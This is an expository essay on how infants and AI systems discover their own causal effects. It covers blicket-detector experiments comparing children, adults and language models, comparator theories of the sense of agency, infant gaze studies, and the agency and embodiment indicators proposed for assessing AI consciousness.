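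More play doesn't necessarily mean better experiments. In *Where Science Starts* (2011), Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz looked for good experiments in children's play. They used a toy that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Some four- and five-year-olds saw that every bead worked, while others saw that only half did. The experimenter then put two joined beads on the toy, and it came on. The children could then play with two pairs of beads, one that could be pulled apart and one that was stuck together.

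Suppose each bead has an even chance of working. Once a pair has turned the toy on, three possibilities remain equally likely: both beads work, only the left one works, or only the right one does. That leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. Testing the left bead alone removes 0.92 bits on average. If all beads are known to work, there is no uncertainty for the test to remove.

The children behaved as if they knew this. Of those who had seen that only some beads worked, about half pulled a pair apart and tried the beads one at a time. Hardly any of the others did. In a second experiment, children had only a pair that could not be pulled apart. Without being shown how, some held it upright so that just one bead touched the toy.

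Some babies failed to separate two possible causes when they kept kicking to move a cartoon face that one arm controlled. Separating causes is much closer to an intervention in Woodward's sense than repeating something that works. But the children who did separate them were about four and a half and had years of experience with conversation, so their success doesn't tell us whether babies who drop or bang a toy that seemed to do something impossible are testing it in the same way.

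### People and language models with the same machine

Psychologists call this kind of toy a blicket detector, because Alison Gopnik and David Sobel used the invented word "blicket" in 2000 for the objects that activate it. The toy is also convenient for comparing people with machines, since a language model can choose objects and read the results as text.

The rule may be OR, meaning that any blicket turns the machine on, or AND, meaning that all the blickets must be present together. In earlier experiments, adults tended to assume an OR rule, while preschoolers readily accepted an AND rule if the evidence supported it. The adults in those experiments had only watched, but in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults choose their own tests. The researchers called the objects "nexioms" so that participants would not recognise the task.

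One group of 102 adults tested any combination of four objects for as long as they liked. Half of these adults faced one rule, and half faced the other. Another 102 adults each watched the tests and results of one person in the first group. Everyone then identified the nexioms and chose between the two rules.

An AND rule is harder to discover. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, so a person begins with 32 hypotheses. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the information gain from a test is log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after).

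Suppose someone tests object A alone. Assuming the machine never turns on when there are no nexioms, nine of the 32 hypotheses predict that it will turn on: the eight OR hypotheses that include A, and the AND hypothesis in which A is the only nexiom. If the machine turns on, the test yields log₂(32/9) = 1.8 bits. If it stays off, 23 hypotheses remain and the test yields only 0.5 bits. With two nexioms and an AND rule, no object turns the machine on by itself.

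The solution is to test all four objects together, then leave out each one in turn. If A and B are the nexioms, the machine will stop when A or B is missing but keep going when C or D is missing. This takes five tests, whereas testing each object alone and then every group of three takes eight.

The adults averaged 9.6 tests under the AND rule and 6.4 under the OR rule. Thirty-four of the 51 who faced the AND rule got everything right, and they averaged 11.2 tests. The other 17 must have averaged only about six, so some may have stopped too soon.

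Under the AND rule, 69 per cent of the adults who chose their tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched the same tests. Those who chose were also better at identifying the rule (82 versus 69 per cent). As in Gerson and Woodward's experiment, learners who acted did better than partners who watched matching events. People who choose a test know which question they are trying to answer. For adults, at least, the advantage needn't involve any special knowledge from the body, since they were only clicking on a screen.

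A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Only 12 per cent of those who faced the AND rule identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests is not enough and that people need to see the results of their own choices. But if these people thought the results came from their own tests, they were receiving false evidence, and we can learn little from their failure about the value of planning.

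The researchers gave six language models the same choice of actions. Each model attempted each rule 24 times.

| Learner | Solved under AND | Solved under OR | Average tests when AND solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
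| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and it used slightly fewer tests when it solved the AND rule. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" humans under the AND rule, but no model could have beaten that group on accuracy because it was defined as the people who had got everything right. The differences between models are more informative, though the 24 attempts covered only six arrangements of the nexioms, four times each.

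All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. Older and smaller models often did poorly at such tasks. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which smaller language models improved with size but were still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

### Passing on knowledge or discovering it

Gopnik, one of Samiei's co-authors, has long argued that language models are more like writing, print and libraries than like children. She calls them a "cultural technology", an idea she discusses in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes her as saying, "Cultural transmission has two sides — imitation and innovation." She thinks language models excel at imitation, while children also innovate.

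Gopnik argues that people discover what causes what by intervening in the world and then write it down, whereas a language model learns to predict what they wrote. The model can pass on their discoveries, but training it to predict text does not reward it for checking whether the text is true. A child who doubts what an adult says about a toy can test the claim by trying the toy. Gopnik was still defending a similar contrast in July 2026, in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

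The nexiom results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view. GPT-5 could not have learned from text which two objects worked, because the researchers varied them. It had to choose interventions and draw conclusions from the results, and it succeeded in 46 of 48 attempts. It may well have learned from text to change one thing at a time, but many of the adults probably did too.

AI systems have also made discoveries that they could not have learned from people, because nobody had made them before. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. A language model proposed changes to computer programs, other software ran and scored the changed programs, and the best ones became the starting point for further changes. AI has since solved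 much more famous problems in mathematics.

Gopnik's distinction holds better for how a language model is trained than for what a finished system can do. Predicting text doesn't test anything, but when engineers let a language model act and see what happens, as in AlphaEvolve and the nexiom experiment, the system can find out things that are not in the text. Mathematics is a favourable case for machines because a computer can check a proof or run a program without touching the physical world, so success there is only indirect evidence that a system could discover what causes a disease.

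The nexiom task also left out much of what a baby has to do. The researchers gave each model a question and told it which four objects to consider, what counted as a test and whether the machine was on. A baby under a mobile has to find the mobile's movement worth explaining and pick out the relevant movement from everything its own body is doing. To compare language models with infants on this, researchers would need to give a model a stream of raw sensations and a body to control, without listing the objects or supplying a question.

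## Whether detecting one's own effects amounts to a sense of agency

Babies and machines can both learn which events depend on their actions, but this may not give either of them a sense of agency, the feeling of control that adults usually have when they cause something. "Agency" covers several things that occur together in adults, but a baby or a machine might have some of them without the others.

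| | What it involves | Example with a mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a contingency | Acting differently because an event depends on one's action | Kicking more when kicks move the mobile |
| Flexible control | Adjusting an action to suit new circumstances | Using the other leg as soon as someone moves the ribbon |
| Representing oneself as the cause | Having the information that one's own action produced an event | Registering that this swing came from one's own kick and that one from a draught |
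| Feeling in control | Having an experience of making something happen | Nothing an observer could see for certain |

A simple reward learner responds to a contingency without representing anything as its own doing. Adults can also control an action without much feeling of doing so, as when a driver deep in conversation steers round a pothole. *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism* describes a dispute over whether linking a stimulus to a response is enough for even a minimal sense of agency.

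### Matching a prediction

The most influential theory of the sense of agency, the comparator account, began as a theory of movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also keeps a copy. A forward model, like the one a babbling robot learns, uses the copy to predict what the movement will look and feel like. The brain then compares the prediction with what the senses report:

mismatch = actual feedback − predicted feedback

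Suppose the brain expects a command to move the hand 10 centimetres. If it does, there is no mismatch, and the brain treats the movement as self-produced. If the hand moves 14 centimetres, something else, such as a push, probably caused the extra 4 centimetres.

Sperry, and separately von Holst and Mittelstaedt, published early evidence for this mechanism in 1950. About fifty years later, other researchers proposed that a match also gives people the feeling of having caused an event. Experiments with adults support a connection. The more researchers distort the timing or position of what people see themselves do on a screen, the more often people judge that they didn't do it. The command seems to matter as well as the sensation, because people find it harder to recognise their own hand on a screen when somebody else moves their fingers.

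In 2019, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius argued in *A match does not make a sense* that this mechanism can't produce a sense of agency by itself. A match carries only the information

equal(prediction, observation)

whereas a sense of agency requires something like

mine(action) and cause(action, event)

The first expression doesn't include a cause or an owner. The brain might not even represent the equality, and might simply sort signals into two groups. The psychologist Jean Mandler made a similar point about factory machines that reliably sort nuts from bolts, though we wouldn't say they have a concept of a nut.

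Zaadnoordijk and colleagues apply the argument to a robot that learned to predict the noise of its own motors and damp it down relative to other sounds. Perhaps the robot only sorts sounds into two groups, which the researchers think of as "self" and "other". Giving the robot those labels in advance wouldn't change much, since it would still only be sorting. To have a sense of agency, it would have to take the further step of inferring, from the match between the predicted and actual noise, that its own movement had made the noise.

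Detecting a match therefore does not prove a sense of agency. A match can also be misleading. In the draughty room with no ribbon, a forward model would learn to predict movement after a kick and would usually be right, so a comparator would attribute to the baby movement that the draught had caused.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists never claimed that a match alone was enough for a sense of agency, but they object to experiments that test only for a match. Researchers can assume that adults make the further inference, but they can't assume that infants or robots do.

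Some researchers recommend testing whether infants anticipate an effect or react when it fails to appear, and ideally whether they are also surprised when it appears without any action. These tests could reveal a causal model, but they would not show that an infant represents the action as *its own*. An infant might expect a mobile to move after a kick just as it expects a lamp to light after its mother presses the switch. Comparing infants who kick with infants whose legs an experimenter moves would help, because both groups would feel the leg move and see the mobile respond, but only the first would have issued the motor command.

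### Looking for signs in the brain and the eyes

Adults tend to hear a sound as quieter when they trigger it themselves, and their brains respond to it less. This effect, called sensory attenuation, is one of the more trusted signs of a sense of agency in adults because it does not depend on asking people how they feel. Kollakowski (2024), in *The Implicit Self in Infancy*, looked for it in 38 infants aged 9 to 10 months. The infants either pressed a button that produced a picture and a sound, watched the same events without pressing, or pressed a button that produced only a picture.

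The infants' brains responded more to the events they had produced, and the difference appeared only about 0.7 to 1 second after the event. In adults, the response to self-produced events is smaller, and the difference appears much earlier. Kollakowski suggests that the infants were still learning what the button did. If so, they may not have been able to predict its effects well enough for this attenuation to occur, and the result provides little evidence about whether they felt in control.

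Infants look longer at a live video of their own movements in some experiments, and at a video that doesn't match their movements in others. Researchers have interpreted both preferences as signs of an early sense of self, but Kollakowski points out that the preferences follow no clear pattern with age. Either preference shows that infants can tell the videos apart, which they could do without recognising themselves in one.

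### Uncovering pictures by looking

In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) set aside the feeling of agency and tested for flexible control. They contrast a child's leg jerking when a doctor taps the knee, which is mere movement, with the child kicking to avoid the tap, which is control. The two kicks could look identical, so the team proposes changing the circumstances and checking whether the movement adapts.

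They chose eye movements because infants control their eyes well before their arms and legs. The analysis included 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months, each of whom saw up to 16 pictures. Every picture had two interesting objects in opposite corners, and the pair of corners alternated from one picture to the next. Each trial went as follows:

1. The infant saw the whole picture for five seconds.
2. Small squares flew across the screen for three seconds until a plain colour covered the picture.
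3. Wherever the infant looked, a small square of the cover vanished. This continued until a fifth of the picture was visible or 30 seconds had passed.
4. The screen froze for five seconds, and looking no longer uncovered anything.

The measure of control was

score = (time on corners with objects − time on the other corners) / total time looking at the screen

An infant that spent 50 per cent of its time on the corners with objects, 30 per cent on the other corners and 20 per cent elsewhere would score 0.2. The infants averaged 0.284 while the picture was visible, and 0.194 both while they were uncovering it and after it froze. All three averages were clearly above zero, so the infants changed where they looked to suit each picture, even when a cover hid most of it.

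Bednarski and colleagues conclude that infants learned that their gaze removed the cover and used this to find the objects. But infants might look at a place because they remember seeing something there. The researchers reply that a leftover habit of looking at the objects should have been strongest at first, but the score rose from 0.15 in the first half of the uncovering phase to 0.216 in the second.

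That reply is weaker than it seems, because by the second half the infants had uncovered more of the objects, and the visible pieces could have drawn their eyes. The researchers excluded looks at visible pieces only when they analyzed the frozen screen, where the score was still 0.188. This shows that infants looked at covered areas near the objects, though memory or a half-visible toy might also explain that. The experiment needed a comparison in which the cover stayed on wherever infants looked. If those infants searched the same corners just as much, the original result would show memory and control of the eyes, but not knowledge that looking removed the cover.

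Older infants scored higher on the frozen screen, but they also scored higher when the picture was fully visible, so they may simply have been more interested in the objects.

Wang, Bolhuis and colleagues (2012), in a paper also called *Infants in Control*, found that infants aged six and eight months learned to move their eyes to make new pictures appear, and anticipated the result after as few as three trials. The ability to adjust an action to the value of its result may develop later. Bednarski and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward for a trained action became less valuable, and children over two and a half then performed the action less than children under two did.

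Even if infants control their gaze in this way, Bednarski and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't test a sense of agency. They don't think anyone can test how an infant who can't speak perceives a situation.

### Kelso's moment of realisation

Kelso is much more confident. He proposes that when feedback from the mobile sharply increases a baby's kicking, the baby suddenly realises that it is moving the mobile and experiences itself as an agent for the first time. He compares this to a "eureka" moment.

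When Kelso and his colleagues published their measurements of how babies' feet and a mobile moved, their university presented the study as revealing the origin of "conscious awareness". In the university's announcement, *Eureka! Groundbreaking Study Uncovers Origin of ‘Conscious Awareness’* (Galoustian, 2023), Kelso says that an abrupt rise in the baby's rate of movement marks the "aha! moment".

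The measurements were of movement, and the central equation in Kelso's model describes only the force driving a leg. Neither contains anything that corresponds to an experience. A baby that had just realised it was in control might even lie still and watch.

Kelso says that a robot running his model would not have agency, because robots are not alive and have no first-person experience. Yet such a robot could show the same surge in kicking. On his own view, then, the surge isn't enough to establish a sense of agency, and the claim that the baby has one depends on a belief about living things that the experiment did not test.

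Timing is also a problem for Kelso's theory that a three-month-old's surge in kicking marks the birth of agency. He thinks agency probably emerges before three months, and cites two-day-old babies who sucked more to produce their mother's voice than another woman's. If newborns already experience themselves as agents, the surge can't be when agency begins, though it might still be a discovery about one toy.

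Researchers could partly test this with adults, who can report what they notice. They could give adults an unfamiliar display to control and check whether their movements surge when they say they have discovered the connection. If the two coincide closely, a surge in babies would be better evidence that they have discovered the connection too, but Bednarski and colleagues caution that similar behaviour in adults and infants need not come from the same experience.

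### Doubts about an infant self

Some researchers question whether infants have a self that could feel in control. Developmental psychologists often distinguish an explicit self, which a person can think and talk about, from an implicit self, thought to be part of acting and perceiving. Many children show signs of an explicit self at around 18 months, when they see a red spot on their nose in a mirror and touch their own nose. According to Philippe Rochat and others, infants can tell themselves apart from their surroundings from birth, because only their own movements produce perfectly matching sights and sensations.

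The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett think talk of an implicit self comes from a confusion about language. In Kollakowski's account of their view, people need the word "my" to settle questions such as whose idea something was. They then suppose the word must name a thing inside them, and look for the same thing in babies. The psychologist Jerome Kagan thought simpler abilities, such as matching what they see with what they feel, could explain the evidence from children under two. He looked for evidence of a self in later behaviour, such as children describing their own actions or reacting emotionally to mastering a task.

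If an implicit self develops into an explicit one, we might expect babies who are good at detecting contingencies to recognise themselves in a mirror earlier. Kollakowski cites a study that found no such correlation, but there has been little research on the question. She concludes that there is too little evidence for an implicit self in infancy, and suggests that infants sort what they perceive into groups that they only later connect with a self.

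This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the conclusion covers only the sense of self, not all experience. A baby might feel its leg move and enjoy the sight of the mobile without thinking about who moved it. *Intentional binding effect in children* cites research in which five-year-olds could distinguish moving a leg on purpose from a knee-jerk reflex. For several years before that, children act skilfully but can't yet clearly say whether they meant to.

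### What a machine gets for free

It can be easy for an artificial agent to detect its own influence because engineers build in the means to do it. The simulated infant that earned rewards for causal influence had a formula for measuring that influence and a record containing only its own actions. It never had to work out whose movement it was observing, which is much of the problem a baby faces.

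Zaadnoordijk and colleagues set a higher standard for machines. An agent would need a model of its surroundings and of itself, a way to represent a detected match so that it could reason about it, and the ability to infer that it had caused the change. Engineers could plausibly build all of this. But Zaadnoordijk and colleagues deliberately leave the feeling of agency out of their argument, and say it is unclear whether artificial systems can have experiences.

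*Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes the functional side of agency, which researchers can monitor, from its phenomenal side, meaning what it is like to be an agent.

### Two indicators of consciousness

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) list 14 "indicator properties" for assessing whether an AI system might be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. They drew these properties from scientific theories of consciousness and related arguments, and assumed as a working hypothesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Two of the properties closely resemble abilities that infants develop through kicking and babbling.

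The *agency* indicator is "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". It counts for more if the system responds flexibly to competing goals, as an animal that is both hungry and thirsty must. The *embodiment* indicator requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use the model in perception or control. For example, when an animal turns its head, the whole visual scene shifts, and an animal that predicts the shift can tell it apart from movement in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the indicator doesn't require a physical body.

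The indicator doesn't strictly require having any effects, either. If consciousness depends only on computation, two systems that compute the same things must be equally conscious, even if one affects its surroundings and the other only seems to because of a long run of coincidences. Butlin and colleagues therefore ask whether a system has learned and uses a model of its effects, and accept that the model could be wrong. The baby in the draughty room could meet this indicator by modelling an effect it didn't have.

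Butlin and colleagues examined three systems that existed in 2023:

- **PaLM-E** combined a language model with a robot, but its parts had learned mainly by imitating people. It had little opportunity to learn how its own outputs changed what it sensed.
- **A virtual rodent** learned by reinforcement to control a simulated body with 38 degrees of freedom. Nothing else in its world moved, so it may never have needed to separate its own effects from outside changes.
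- **AdA**, a DeepMind agent that learned new tasks in a simulated 3D world, had also trained to predict what would come next from its past observations and actions. They considered it the most likely of the three to be embodied in their sense.

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a model of its own effects, because it may perform a task well with or without one. Infant researchers have the same difficulty interpreting kicking. With a machine, however, researchers can also look for the model inside the network.

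### How little would qualify

Simple systems might meet both indicators. Butlin and colleagues noticed this problem with a popular textbook definition of an agent as anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. They added that an agent's outputs must affect its later inputs, and that it must pursue goals and learn which outputs help achieve them. A thermostat fails the learning requirement because its designer decided how it should respond.

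But a very small learning program would meet the basic part of the agency indicator. For example, a program could choose between kicking and resting when a toy is either swinging or still. Its kicks affect whether the toy will be swinging next, and it learns from reward which action to choose. It needs to store only four numbers, one for the value of each action in each state. Competing goals need not add much, since a program could keep separate scores for hunger and thirst and choose the action with the highest total.

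The embodiment indicator is harder to meet, but a system needn't be anything close to an animal to do so. Butlin and colleagues describe a good example, a system that estimated its current position by combining delayed sensory signals with predictions of its own movements. It controlled only fairly simple bodies in virtual environments.

This objection isn't decisive, because Butlin and colleagues claim only that systems with more of the 14 properties are better candidates for consciousness, not that meeting these two indicators proves it. They call their criteria for agency "relatively minimal" and say that some combinations of indicators make a stronger case than others. In 2023 they did not consider any existing system a strong candidate. However, they gave no numerical weights, so readers can't use the list to work out how much meeting two indicators should raise their estimate that the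 four-number program is conscious. If it should hardly raise it at all, most of the evidence for consciousness must come from the other indicators or from more demanding versions of these two.

People can also be too quick to claim that a system meets the indicators. *Position Paper* (2024), which proposes a kind of AI that acts on language and sensory input, states that its system meets both, and that researchers could therefore potentially quantify aspects of its consciousness. Its evidence is that the system chooses goal-directed actions and learns how they relate to outcomes. That doesn't show whether the system uses a model of its effects in perception or control, and the indicators provide no scale for measuring consciousness.

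*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), however, argues that even if an AI had every property on the list, we should remain undecided about whether it is conscious. Some biological theories tie consciousness to living tissue, and if one of them is correct, the working hypothesis behind the list is false.

Whether a system has moral status is a further question, because it could be conscious without having experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin and colleagues consider it very plausible that anything capable of conscious suffering deserves moral consideration. They suspect that many conscious agents would have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, since agents have to evaluate their options, but they did not examine theories of such experiences. They also warn that we could do harm by neglecting systems that can suffer, or by diverting care from people and animals to systems that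 can't. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) also lists the same two indicators, as "minimal agency" and "embodiment".
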